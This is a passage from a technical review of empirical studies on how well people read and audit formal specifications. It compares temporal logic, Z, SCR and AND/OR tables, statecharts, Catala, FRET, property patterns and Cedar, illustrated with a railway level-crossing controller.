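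One participant described a better method, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to be caught and ask whether the specification would stop it. Applied to the crossing, this means imagining a controller that obeys the rule but tries to cause a collision. That controller would leave the gate open until the train had passed, which the extra `F` allows.

Unlike Siu and colleagues, Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications. This could be due to the two-answer format, the small sample, or the requirement to produce a losing path before rejecting a specification. The bias toward accepting specifications is therefore plausible, and worrying if real, but its size is uncertain.

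### Comparing 45 percent with 65 percent

Hurley and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 65 percent, against 45 percent in the earlier experiment. Part of this difference could be due to guessing, because their participants chose between two answers, while those in the earlier experiment chose among three. Suppose that people know the answer in a fraction k of cases and guess evenly in the rest. With three answers, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/3, so a score of 45 percent gives k = 0.175. With two answers, it is k + (1 − k)/2, so 65 percent gives k = 0.30. Under this assumption, the difference falls from 20 percentage points to 12.5.

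Even this correction is unreliable, because it assumes that people guess evenly among the possible answers. If the participants in the earlier experiment had answered "valid" whenever they were unsure, they would have scored at least 50 percent on average. They scored lower, so they must sometimes have rejected valid specifications or misjudged why a specification was invalid.

The experiments also differed in their games and in how they treated people who gave up. Specifications had 17 to 49 symbols in the earlier experiment and 43 to 97 in the later one. Neither percentage reliably estimates how often an auditor would be right.

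### Experiments with Z

Many of the older experiments used Z, a specification language based on set theory and logic, in which writers divide a specification into blocks called schemas. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot asked 120 people who knew Z, and had used it for 4.6 years on average, what followed from a few lines of specification. Drawing conclusions is a fourth task that judging a guarantee also requires.

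In one question, a reactor control program had the rule that if the cooler's temperature is above the maximum, the reported status is not "OK". Participants learned that the status was not "OK" and had to say what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the rule does not exclude other causes. Someone relying on their knowledge of reactors may still conclude that the cooler is too hot.

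In this experiment on "if … then" rules, people who saw realistic material were right 90 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for people who saw abstract colors and shapes. But in the other experiments, the abstract group often did better. Meaningful names probably help readers follow a formula but also lead them to assume things that are not in it. For example, a reader of the crossing's rule might take `gate_down` to mean that the gate comes down in time, because crossing gates are meant to do that.

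Participants also made more errors when they had to reason backwards through a rule. Given "if p, then q" and p, they concluded q 98 percent of the time. Given the same rule and "not q", they correctly concluded "not p" only 83 percent of the time. A writer can spare readers this harder step by restating the rule as "if not q, then not p". Using a statistical model built from these results, Vinter and colleagues predicted that such a change would cut an expert's risk of error in a realistic example from 4.4 to 0.5 percent. The exact figures deserve little weight, since they come from one experiment and the model explains only 18 percent of the variation in its data.

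In an earlier pilot by the same team, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. More readers of the same kind would not have caught it. Vinter and colleagues warn that teams may overlook such shared errors when they review one another's work.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students near the end of a course on Z, who could already write specifications of their own. Their multiple-choice answers were correct:

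- 89 percent of the time on questions about mathematical symbols;
- 83 percent of the time on a single implication;
- 66 percent of the time on an implication inside another implication;
- 63 percent of the time on incomplete operations, which do not say what happens in some situations.

The low score on incomplete operations is the most relevant to audits, because it concerns what a specification leaves out. In one example, an operation for adding an item had a precondition that did not cover every case. The students knew they were taking a test and had a list of possible outcomes to choose from. An auditor has no such list and may not think to ask about the missing case.

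The layout of a specification also affects how well people understand it. Finney, Fedorec and Fenton (1997), in *The effects of structure on the comprehensibility of formal specifications*, specified the same telephone directory in three ways and gave each version to a different group of students. The 65 students had been taught Z for about 40 hours. They had an hour to answer 20 questions, which asked them to find information, explain the notation, relate it to the directory, and add a feature.

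The group with one block of 110 lines scored 20.5 out of 60 on average. The group with six main schemas of about 20 lines each scored 26.7, and the group with 18 smaller schemas scored 27.5. Splitting up the single block improved scores significantly, with no significant further gain from the smaller schemas. The best group got less than half of the marks, though the test involved adding a feature, which is a writing task and may have lowered the scores.

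Finney and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which meaningful variable names affected how well people understood a specification. Comments in ordinary language were associated with good understanding but did not ensure it.

Whether a formal specification is hard to read also depends on what people would read instead. Snook and Harrison compared a Z specification with Java code that implemented it and found little difference in how well people understood them. Carew, Exton and colleagues (2005), in *Preliminary Study to Empirically Investigate the Comprehensibility of Requirements Specifications*, relied on that result when they used Java as a substitute for a formal language. They gave four postgraduate students the legal text of the rules for transferring surplus votes in Irish elections, and four others a Java version.

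The median score was 6.5 out of 10 for the legal text and 3.5 for Java. This difference was not statistically significant, but readers of the legal text took significantly less time per correct answer. The pilot had eight participants, its Java text was longer and spread over six files, and it tested no formal notation, so it provides very little evidence about formal specifications. Legal prose can also be hard to read. One participant, who thought aloud, became frustrated with the legal text and finished in ten minutes with four correct answers. Graphical notation may be easier than either. In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, by Razali, Snook and colleagues, 41 students worked faster with a partly graphical specification than with a purely textual one.

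### How far the results apply to audits

Siu and colleagues decline to apply their accuracy figure directly to people who check real robots. Their participants were given small, artificial problems, and a defender of formal specifications could object that professional auditors work under quite different conditions.

The problems were probably easier because they were small. A real system's specification has more conditions to misread and more ways for them to interact. The experiments with games found no significant effect of length or nesting, but their specifications covered a narrow range, and Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer found that nested implications were harder. Auditors, however, may spend weeks with one specification, and they know its subject. None of these experiments had domain experts check a model of their own field, so they don't show how much a signaling engineer's knowledge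 would help with the crossing.

Lack of training explains some of the errors. The games taught many participants a new logic and tested them on it in a single session. People with more experience did better. Researchers made fewer errors than students on all three of Greenman and colleagues' tasks, and in the Z experiment on "if … then" rules, years of experience correlated with correct answers (0.41). But experience did not eliminate the errors, and most of Finney's students still had low scores after 40 hours of teaching.

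Formal-methods courses may also teach the wrong skill for an audit. Siu and colleagues point out that students get little practice checking whole specifications by hand, and that experience finding flaws in rules may be more useful than experience writing them. Hurley and colleagues propose testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose work involves finding cases that satisfy a rule but defeat its purpose. The proposal is sensible, but they have not run the test.

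Only 13 participants in one game and 7 in the other rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, which is too few to estimate how well experts judge guarantees. The 29 researchers recruited by Greenman and colleagues are better evidence about experts, but they only paraphrased and wrote formulas and judged single traces. Their error rate on traces was only 3 percent, but it could be higher for guarantees, because the paths that people drew in Hurley and colleagues' experiment show that someone can succeed with single traces and still misjudge the whole specification.

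The objection about tools is the strongest. Engineers rarely check a temporal formula by eye alone, and in both games a computer could have found a losing plan, because the conditions for winning are easy to formalize. But Hurley and colleagues used those conditions to represent human intentions that nobody has managed to write down. When the intentions are unwritten, a computer can produce runs that the specification permits, but people have to judge whether the runs are acceptable.

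The path checker, the only tool in these experiments, showed participants whether a path satisfied the specification, but they still had to do the hardest part, thinking of the dangerous path, themselves. Both teams that ran the games suggest showing people example runs, and Hurley and colleagues suggest having a computer pick out unusual ones. For the faulty crossing rule, such a tool could display a train passing an open gate. The reader would then only need to recognize that this must not happen, without having to imagine the run or know what `F` means.

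## Tables and diagrams as formal notation

Changing the format of a specification did not significantly help Siu and colleagues' participants work out what it allowed, but some notations directly show part of what readers would otherwise have to work out. In a well-designed table, a case that nobody has dealt with leaves a gap that a reader or a computer can find, whereas a list of formulas doesn't show that one is missing.

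### Tables of cases

The Software Cost Reduction method, or SCR, began with the flight program of the US Navy's A-7 attack aircraft. Engineers wrote the program's requirements as tables so that people who work with aircraft could understand them. Reviewers in Canada later used similar tables to check the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear plant. *Applying the SCR Requirements Method* (Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj, 2000) reports that the largest application of SCR before the paper's publication was in 1994, when Lockheed used it to specify the flight program of the C-130J transport aircraft, which had more than 250,000 lines of code.

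An SCR specification names the quantities the system measures and those it controls. It groups the system's states into modes, such as takeoff and landing. Some tables list the events that move the system between modes, and others each give the value of one output in each mode and under each condition. A reader who wants to know when a particular output changes can therefore start from a single table.

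The level crossing controller is simple enough to need only one. Suppose that `near` is true while any part of a train is between the first sensor and the road, and that `train_in` is true while any part is on the road. Suppose also that someone noticed that nothing required the gate to reopen, and added a rule that it must rise after ten minutes. `long_wait` is true once the gate has been down for ten minutes.

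| Situation | `near` | `train_in` | `long_wait` | Command to the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track clear | no | no | any | raise |
| Train approaching | yes | no | any | lower |
| Train on the road | no | yes | any | lower |
| Drivers waiting too long | any | any | yes | raise |

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but no row applies when `near` and `train_in` are both true and `long_wait` is false. This combination occurs with almost every train, because its front reaches the road while its rear is still approaching. A modeler who pictured the train as a point would overlook the case, and a programmer would then have to invent a command for it.

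Two rows of the table also overlap. If a short train stalls on the road for more than ten minutes, one row lowers the gate and the other raises it.

Finding these two faults takes no knowledge of railways. If c₁, …, cₙ are the conditions for the rows, a computer can check that c₁ ∨ … ∨ cₙ ("at least one of them is true") always holds, which means every case has a row. It can also check that no two rows with different commands apply at the same time. Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj describe SCR tools that check for both missing cases and conflicts.

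Correcting the table does take knowledge of railways, because the gate must stay down in front of a stalled train. If a reviewer resolved the conflict wrongly and filled the gap, the table would pass both checks and still raise the gate with a train on the road. A verifier could catch this only by comparing the table with a correct safety rule. The check for gaps also covers only the conditions that have columns. The table has no column for a broken sensor, so a computer would not report that case as missing.

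### AND/OR tables and the TCAS II review

A single condition can be too complicated to read comfortably as a formula. AND/OR tables address this. They belong to RSML, the Requirements State Machine Language, which Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992), in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, applied to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A later language from Leveson's group, SpecTRM-RL, uses them too. Each row is a basic condition, and each column is one combination that is enough to make the whole rule true. T means true, F means false, and a dot means that the condition doesn't matter. The rule for lowering the gate needs two columns:

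| Lower the gate if | Either | Or |
|---|---|---|
| `near` | T | · |
| `train_in` | · | T |

When a train is partly on the road and partly approaching it, both columns match and the gate comes down. The dots close the gap in the earlier table by covering the combination its author forgot.

Airliners with more than 30 seats carry TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. The RSML text became its official specification. *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, by Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, reports that most of the errors found in that text involved internal broadcast events. These are signals that one part of a model sends to the others to control the order in which they react. Reviewers had great difficulty with them and interpreted the resulting state changes differently from one another. Leveson's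 group left such events out of SpecTRM-RL, where the order depends on which values each part needs.

Heimdahl and Leveson also used an automated tool to check whether the TCAS II specification defined a behavior for every possible input and whether any two behaviors conflicted. Such tools can produce many false alarms. For example, x − y > 1200 and x < 1200 + y can never both be true, but a tool that treats the two comparisons as unrelated will report a conflict between rules that use them. People then have to sort the real errors from the false alarms, which is slow and leads to mistakes.

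Zimmerman and colleagues conclude from their experience with such systems that human experts, not automated tools, will find the most significant errors and omissions. Their example is whether a specification includes every condition under which an aircraft's elevator must move to keep the aircraft stable, which no tool can determine from the specification alone. They add that engineers don't trust an analysis of a model unless they can confirm for themselves that the model matches the system they meant to design. Their conclusion about who finds the most significant errors is plausible, but they give no count of errors by importance and by who found them.

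Evidence from SCR suggests a more even division of labor between people and tools. Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues agree that human inspection can detect many specification errors, but report that tools find some that inspections miss and certain kinds more cheaply. Engineers at Rockwell-Collins found 24 errors, many of them serious, in the requirements for an example flight guidance system. They found a third while writing the tables, a third with the consistency checker and a third by running the specification in a simulator. So people noticed about 16 of the 24 errors while writing the specification or running it.

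### Statecharts and data-flow diagrams

Tables suit questions about a single output, but they make it hard to see how a system moves through its modes over time. Statecharts show this directly. *Statecharts in the Making* describes how David Harel developed them while advising Israel Aircraft Industries on a fighter aircraft in 1982 and 1983. The engineers' specification, written in structured English, filled two volumes of 900 to 1,000 pages each. When Harel asked what happened if the pilot pressed a certain button, the engineers would find the answer in one volume and an exception to it in the other. After eight or nine such questions, even the air force often didn't know the answer.

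The engineers naturally talked about modes and about what moves the aircraft from one mode to another. A conventional state diagram has a box for each state and an arrow for each move, but it needs a separate box for every combination of the parts' states. A gate that can be up, lowering, down or raising and a train that can be far, near or on the road together need 12 boxes, and ten independent on-off switches need 1,024.

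Statecharts reduce the number of boxes and arrows in two ways. Parts of a system that run at the same time appear side by side, so the gate and the train need only 4 + 3 = 7 boxes. Boxes can also contain other boxes, and an arrow from the outer box applies to every state inside it. If the four gate states are inside a box called "in service", a single arrow from that box to "fault" can replace four. A controller that closes the gate and never reopens it would also be easy to spot, because its "down" box would have no arrow leading out.

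Harel at first wrote the behavior as text and drew diagrams only to explain it. He noticed that the engineers understood the diagrams much better and had begun to argue over them instead of the text, so he made the diagrams the specification. This is the inventor's own recollection, and he was at the meetings to explain his diagrams, so it is weak evidence of how well an engineer would read one alone.

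Engineers using SCADE and Simulink, two commercial tools for designing control software, draw data-flow diagrams in which boxes perform calculations and lines carry values between them. A SCADE program calculates its outputs once per cycle from the current inputs and stored values. Simulink can also represent continuous motion, so engineers use it to model a machine's surroundings as well as its controller.

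A data-flow diagram makes it easy to see which measurements can affect an output. At the level crossing, a line would connect the sensor to the gate command, but no line would connect a measurement of the train's speed to it. A signaling engineer could see that the controller treats fast and slow trains alike, and ask what happens now that trains run at 70 m/s. But the sequence of modes is hard to follow in such a diagram, and the reader may have to open a box to see a crucial number.

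### Which features help readers

Zimmerman and colleagues tested six features of state-based notations. Their participants were 12 graduate students, six in computer science and six in aeronautics, who received a written introduction to state machines the week before. For each feature, the students saw two to four equivalent specifications of a real but small aerospace system. They answered about a dozen questions, which involved finding an item, explaining the notation, predicting what the system would do and changing the specification. They also ranked the versions. The session took 2¾ to 4 hours.

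| Feature | Versions compared | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Overall structure | Table, diagram, text | 11 of 12 found the table or the diagram most readable |
| Conditions | AND/OR table, text, logic gates, formulas | 9 ranked the table most readable; 7 ranked formulas least readable |
| Macros (names that stand for longer conditions) | With and without | 11 chose the version without macros when free to choose; 11 found the version with macros easier to edit |
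| Internal events | With and without | 7 found events more readable, but 11 failed to edit that version correctly |
| Boxes inside boxes | Nested and flat | All 12 preferred nesting, but 6 misread it without noticing |
| Grouping of arrows | By starting state or by destination | 7 found the two interchangeable |

The nesting result is the most worrying for an audit. Half of the students made errors with the nested version that they did not make with the equivalent flat one, though everyone considered nesting easier to read. Asking the students whether they understood the diagram would not have revealed these errors.

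The case for tables rests mostly on the students' preferences, since they generally answered the questions about conditions well in every notation. Their answers about the overall structure give some evidence on accuracy. All the aeronautics students answered correctly with the tabular version, but that version caused most of the computer scientists' mistakes. Zimmerman and colleagues disclose that Leveson's group had designed two of the five languages that inspired the experiment, including the one that introduced AND/OR tables. They also wrote all four versions of the conditions as lists of alternative combinations, the form an AND/OR table needs, and acknowledge that this may have hidden advantages of the other notations.

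The aeronautics students took almost four hours and the computer scientists about three, with similar accuracy. Zimmerman and colleagues had expected knowledge of aircraft to help more than it did. Their questions concerned what the specification meant, not whether it was right for an aircraft. Auditors also have to judge whether it is right, and an aeronautical engineer should have a much larger advantage in that task.

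Razali and colleagues' students worked faster with UML-B, a partly graphical notation, than with plain B, a language based on set theory. UML-B combines class diagrams and statecharts with text in B. Each student worked with one system in B and another in UML-B, so that differences in ability would not favor either notation. They averaged 0.75 marks per minute with UML-B and 0.66 with B. When they had to modify the model, they averaged 0.98 with UML-B and 0.68 with B.

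The paper concludes that UML-B could be "up to 16%" easier to understand overall, but that figure wrongly treats a difference of 0.16 marks per minute as a percentage. The difference is the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval that starts at 0.01. The best estimate is about 0.09 marks per minute, or 13 percent of the rate for B, and the true advantage could be close to zero.

*Comprehensibility of UML-B*, by Razali, Snook and colleagues, reports a second experiment that gives stronger support. It compared UML-B with Event-B, a successor to B, using 36 students. On questions that asked them to apply what they had read to a new situation, the students earned 0.96 marks per minute with UML-B and 0.71 with Event-B. The confidence interval for the difference was 0.11 to 0.39.

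Both experiments used small models. In the first, the UML-B version had one class diagram with four classes and two statecharts with two states each, while the B version was five pages long. The measure also combines speed with accuracy, and someone auditing a dangerous system should care much more about accuracy. The students were not looking for planted errors.

The students' preferences also conflicted with their results. After the first experiment, 15 of the 34 who gave a preference chose B, 10 chose UML-B and 9 chose both. Some called UML-B "messy" because its information was spread across several diagrams. The students had received about nine hours of teaching on B and one on UML-B, so familiarity may explain the preference. Eight students had missed the UML-B hour. Seven of them still scored faster with UML-B, but five of the eight preferred B. Together with the misread nesting, this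 suggests that a team should choose a notation by testing its readers rather than asking which they prefer.

### The case against pictures

Much of a diagram's meaning depends on conventions that readers have to learn. In *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995), Marian Petre reports that the difference between text and pictures matters less than whether a notation supports the conventions that experts expect. For instance, an electronics engineer knows that designers place related parts together, while a beginner may not notice the grouping or may read meaning into accidental placement. Diagrams therefore need trained readers, as formulas do, though their familiar look may hide this. In a doctoral thesis on UML-B, Razali similarly concludes that the method is accessible only to users who understand the principles and roles of both its notations and have good tools.

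A more serious problem with Statecharts is that the same drawing can mean different things in different versions. About 20 versions already existed when von der Beeck surveyed the field in *A comparison of Statecharts variants* (1994). *Statecharts*, by Van Mierlo and Vangheluwe, names four tools that each implement a different variant of Harel's original rules. New versions still appear, such as *ConStaBL* (2023), which adds variables that belong to a single state.

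The differences affect behavior. In the version used by UML, a standard family of software diagrams, events wait in a queue, and the system finishes reacting to one before it takes the next. In the version used by Statemate, an early statechart tool, events are transmitted without delay, as *Model Checking of Statechart Models* explains. Suppose one train clears the crossing just as another passes the sensor. With a queue, the controller might start to raise the gate before reacting to the second train. If it receives both events in the same step, it could keep the gate down. A signaling engineer who had learned one version could approve a drawing that the verifier interprets by the other. Each statechart therefore needs a named, exact set of rules, which belongs to the trust base.

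Diagrams also get harder to read as they grow. Harel rejected flat state diagrams for the aircraft partly because they would have turned into "spaghetti". Nesting helps, but Prochnow (2008) found that the usual ways of drawing statecharts still often lead to complex models. When a diagram no longer fits on a page, the reader can't see everything together and has to remember one part while looking at another.

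AND/OR tables also grow, because they have to write out every combination. In Zimmerman and colleagues' specification of one flight mode, a rule that took three numbered items in English needed eight columns. Macros shorten such tables, but the students complained about turning pages to look up the names. Software that expands names in place would probably remove most of this difficulty. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that their small examples did not test scale, which matters because a flat specification may be easy to read with ten states but not with 10³⁰.

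### Choosing a notation

No experiment has compared all these notations on the same audit task, so any advice on choosing among them has to rest partly on what each one shows. The choice should depend on the question the reader has to answer.

| Question for the reader | Suitable notation | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do in each case? | SCR table | Conditions that have no column |
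| When exactly does a complicated condition hold? | AND/OR table | Many columns, and names defined elsewhere |
| Which modes exist, and what can follow what? | Statechart | Nested boxes, internal events and the version of the rules |
| Which measurements affect an output, and how? | Data-flow diagram | Numbers hidden inside boxes |
| What must always or eventually happen, and how soon? | Temporal logic with an English paraphrase | Misread operators, such as "until" |

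Most systems need more than one notation. For the level crossing, a table suits the controller, and a data-flow diagram or a few equations suit the train's motion, but the safety rule is still a line of temporal logic. A statechart can give an overview of the modes, with tables for the conditions on its arrows. Students in Zimmerman and colleagues' study found diagrams useful for an overview but cumbersome for answering questions about what triggers a change.

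Several views of one system can contradict each other if people maintain them separately, so a tool should generate them from a single source. UML-B, for example, generates the Event-B text from the diagrams each time the user saves the model. Reviewers can then read whichever view suits their question, provided that the translation between the views is correct.

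## Languages designed for experts in one domain

A domain-specific language is a formal notation for a single field, such as tax law or railway signaling. It replaces general logic with the field's own terms. Unlike tables and diagrams, which change how a specification looks, it changes what the specification can describe.

Such a language can also forbid statements that make no sense in the field. In plain logic, a modeler could compare a train's speed with the gate's closing time, because both are numbers. A language for level crossings could treat speeds and durations as different types and reject the comparison. It could offer a ready-made rule, "gate protects road", so users wouldn't have to decide whether the formula behind it needs an `F`.

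These languages also have drawbacks. A language for trains and gates may have no word for a pedestrian who climbs over the gate, so an expert who thinks of this case has to leave it out or ask for a change to the language. A translator has to turn the expert's text into logic, so the translator becomes part of the trust base. Familiar words can also mislead, because each has one fixed technical meaning that may differ from what the expert has in mind.

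### Catala and the text of the law

Catala is a programming language for laws that amount to calculations, such as taxes and benefits. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) based its design on the way legislators write, with the general rule first and the exceptions after it, sometimes much later. For example, Section 121 of the US tax code exempts the profit from selling one's main home. One paragraph limits the exemption to $250,000, the next raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and a later one withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years.

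Programmers often have to test for exceptions first, so their code doesn't follow the order of the law. Catala avoids this by using default logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception applies. A programmer can therefore put each piece of code beside the paragraph it translates, and a lawyer can compare the two. But *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on a testing tool for Catala, points out that a general rule may come from the tax code and its exception from the family code, in a different file. A lawyer could approve every line beside the general rule without knowing that the exception exists.

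Merigoux and colleagues expect a programmer to write Catala code while a lawyer watches and reviews it. They found a different practice through interviews in a French administration, where lawyers write a specification in prose and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the law. The prose leaves so much open that the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers.

Some choices may never come up in such calls. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* identifies three types of small programming choices that had gone unnoticed. For the paper, researchers rebuilt the code that calculates housing benefit and met the officials who write the housing law.

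Working in pairs is slow. Four two-hour sessions with specialist lawyers covered about 15 percent of Section 121. Partly for this reason, *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, tests whether language models can write Catala.

The team also translated the rules for French family benefits, which come from 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. The translation is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. The team compared its results with those of a state-sponsored online simulator and found no disagreement. The simulator did not cover children in the custody of social services, so the team read the code behind it, which belongs to an open-source project called OpenFisca. They found that OpenFisca applied the income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, whom the law exempts. The project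 corrected the error after the team reported it.

The bug was in the code behind a simulator, although Merigoux and colleagues call it a bug in the official implementation. The comparison did not involve the program that pays the benefits. It still shows what careful reading can add to testing, because the test cases had missed the error. But if both teams had misread an article in the same way, neither method would have revealed the mistake.

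Other projects that turn law into code have a similar weakness. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that researchers checked their code against the administration's own program, a calculator, other versions of the same code, or a single official outcome. None used independent records of real outcomes across several versions of a law.

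Even an ordinary legal phrase like "one month after January 31" can be ambiguous, since it could mean the last day of February or March 1. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes how Catala now lets programmers state a rule for rounding such dates in each function, and how its compiler can use an analysis tool to check whether the choice of rule could change the result. Without that analysis, a lawyer reading "one month" in the code would have no reason to suspect a problem.

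Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove the core steps of Catala's compiler correct, but users still have to trust the rest of the compiler.

There is little evidence that lawyers can check Catala code. The OCaml download page *package catala* claims that lawyers can review the code and certify it as correct. Merigoux and colleagues tried this with 18 law students who had never programmed. The students heard a 30-minute talk about the project and a 15-minute introduction to Section 121, read the code for ten minutes, and then asked the designers questions for 15 minutes. The designers had planted an error in the code, a ≥ in place of a ≤.

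At the end, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Two of them had already spotted the error, which suggests that some students misunderstood the question. The other five had missed it and were willing to certify code that was wrong. Merigoux and colleagues find the seven answers very encouraging after a two-hour course, but for an audit the five who missed the error matter more.

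The designers acknowledge that the study lacks scientific rigor. The French students were reading American tax law, and no comparison group read the same rules in an ordinary programming language. So the study suggests that lawyers can learn to follow Catala code quickly, but the claim that they can certify it remains untested.

### FRET and restricted English

FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, translates a restricted form of English, called FRETISH, into temporal logic. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists the fields of a FRETISH sentence: scope, condition, component, "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and response are required.

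Suppose the railway requires that "when a train is approaching, the gate closes within 10 seconds". In FRETISH this becomes `when (near) the crossing shall within 10 seconds satisfy (gate_down)`.

| Field | Entry | What it adds to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | empty, so the rule covers the whole run | `G( … )` |
| Condition | `when (near)` | `near → …` |
| Component | `the crossing` | nothing; it names the part responsible |
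| Probability | empty | nothing |
| Timing | `within 10 seconds` | `F[0,10]` |
| Response | `satisfy (gate_down)` | `gate_down` |

The most direct reading of these entries gives `G(near → F[0,10] gate_down)`, which applies at every moment while the train is approaching. But "when" could also refer only to the moment the train passes the sensor. The formula would then be `G(arrives → F[0,10] gate_down)`, where `arrives` is true only at the instant `near` becomes true.

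Suppose the gate closes after 9 seconds, opens again after 12 and stays open, while the train is still on its way. This run satisfies the second formula but violates the first. In a formal language, "when" must have one of these meanings, and an expert who reads only the English sentence may assume the other.

FRET's developers anticipated such problems. According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), the tool explains each requirement in words and with a diagram, and has a simulator for resolving subtle questions of meaning. An expert could use the simulator to try the run in which the gate opens too early. *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022) also recommends the explanations and diagrams as a sanity check on written requirements.

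Users can also arrange requirements as parents and children, but *Plenty to FRET About* warns that these links only help with organization and have no logical meaning. A reader who saw three verified requirements under a general one might wrongly conclude that the general one must hold too. FRET can also turn requirements into checks for Simulink diagrams and into monitors for running systems. Engineers who rely on either translation have to trust that it is correct.

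*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) summarizes four case studies in which researchers wrote requirements in FRETISH and then used them with other formal tools. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that the industrial partner in work on an aircraft engine controller found the FRETISH requirements "much more clear" than the original English. The partner also said that FRET was useful because it forced people to think about what the English meant. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) reports that neither the engineers nor the formal-methods specialists faced a steep learning curve.

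These opinions are some evidence, because the partner knew the engine and had to work with the result. But they come from people who took part in the project, and someone can find a requirement clear without noticing that it is wrong.

### Property patterns against raw temporal logic

Property specification patterns also replace operators with fixed phrases, but they apply to temporal properties in any field. Matthew Dwyer and colleagues proposed the patterns and checked them against more than 500 temporal properties they had collected from existing specifications. *Events in Linear-Time Properties* reports that over 90 percent of these properties fitted one of the patterns, and asserts that the patterns let non-experts read and write formal specifications.

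Each pattern has a name and a short phrase, and a scope can limit it to part of a run. Three patterns could seem to suit the level crossing:

- `train_in leads-to gate_down` is the faulty rule with the extra `F`. In this form, a reader may notice more easily that the gate can come down after the train;
- `gate_down precedes train_in` sounds right but is much too weak. It requires the gate to have been down at least once before the first train, so every later train could cross in front of an open gate;
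- `(train_in and not gate_down) never occurs` is the correct rule.

An English speaker would probably take "precedes" to apply to each train separately. The phrase is easier to read than its formula, but readers are also more likely to misunderstand it without noticing.

Each phrase also needs a correct translation. In the thesis *Formalization and Verification of Property Specification Patterns*, Bryndin points out that the pattern catalog defined its patterns informally and offered unverified translations. Bryndin wrote formal definitions and proved that the translations into linear temporal logic were correct under those definitions.

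The best evidence on readers comes from two experiments by Christoph Czepa and Uwe Zdun, with 216 participants in total. Participants saw a specification and a trace and judged whether a given truth value was correct. They understood patterns significantly better than linear temporal logic or EPL, a language for querying streams of events, and they understood EPL better than temporal logic. Novices and moderately advanced participants did not differ much.

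Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, summarize those results and report a further experiment on writing. They randomly assigned 215 computing students to one of the three languages. The students had a week to prepare, could use notes, and had up to 90 minutes to formalize five rules from banking, medicine and construction. Three graders then scored how far each answer captured the meaning of the rule. The average scores, after the exclusion of eight students, were:

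| Students | Temporal logic | Patterns | EPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's course | 28% | 50% | 38% |
| Master's course | 31% | 47% | 50% |
| From either course, with at least a year of industry experience | 31% | 49% | 44% |

Patterns had a large advantage over temporal logic. A randomly chosen bachelor's student using patterns would score higher than one using temporal logic about 84 percent of the time and lower about 15 percent of the time. The difference between these figures, 0.69, is an effect size called Cliff's delta, which was 0.56 for master's students. The languages did not differ significantly in how long people took.

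Even with patterns, the students captured only about half of the intended meaning, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the master's course, students in the temporal-logic group agreed that their formalization was correct in 46 percent of their answers to a question about confidence, but the group's average score was 31 percent.

These experiments are strong evidence that software students find fixed phrases easier than temporal operators. They provide much less evidence about domain experts, because no loan officers, surgeons or building contractors took part. Participants in the reading task also judged only single traces. When Siu and colleagues asked people to judge what a whole specification guarantees, English text did not help significantly more than formulas. Fixed phrases therefore probably help people understand what a rule says, but may not help them think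 of a bad trace that the rule allows.

### Railway interlockings and access rules

An interlocking is equipment that prevents dangerous combinations of signals and track settings, for instance by keeping a signal at red while a train occupies the track ahead. Solid State Interlocking, one type used in the UK, runs the same core software at every site, with a separate set of rules for each. Engineers write these rules in the Geographic Data Language, which covers the site's signaling equipment and the interlocking's internal timers.

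*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) describes a tool that verifies these rules in the form signaling engineers write them. When a check fails, the tool reports the problem in the engineers' own notation. Engineers therefore don't have to learn mathematical notation, a requirement that has kept much academic work on railway verification out of industry. A group led by Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway, approved the tool, and engineers have used it on several commercial projects.

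Engineers are more likely to understand this language than one invented for a verification project, because they already use it in their work. But commercial use doesn't show how many errors they would miss when reading it. The proof also depends on the tool interpreting each rule the same way the core software does.

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for writing policies about who may do what in a computer system. A hospital could write one policy that permits doctors to read medical records and another that forbids it when the patient has blocked access. Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does, so a reader does not have to work out the order in which the policies take effect.

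The word `forbid` can still mislead. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If the hospital's `forbid` policy looks up a field called `blocked` and an older record lacks that field, the lookup causes an error, Cedar ignores the policy, and the doctor gets access. An administrator who relied on the everyday meaning of "forbid" would expect Cedar to deny access. Cedar's validator helps writers avoid mistakes by checking policies against declared data types.

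Cedar's designers kept the language small enough for a program to translate policies into formulas that an automatic solver can always decide. After rewriting a set of policies, an administrator can use the solver to search for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. If the solver proves that there is none, the two versions are equivalent. This check catches accidental changes, but not mistakes that were already in the original policies.

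*Cedar* (2024), which presents the design of the Cedar language, compares it with two others, OpenFGA and Rego, and describes Cedar policies as equally or more readable. The paper measures speed, but it calls the readability comparison subjective and does not test it.

### Domain modules for AI agents

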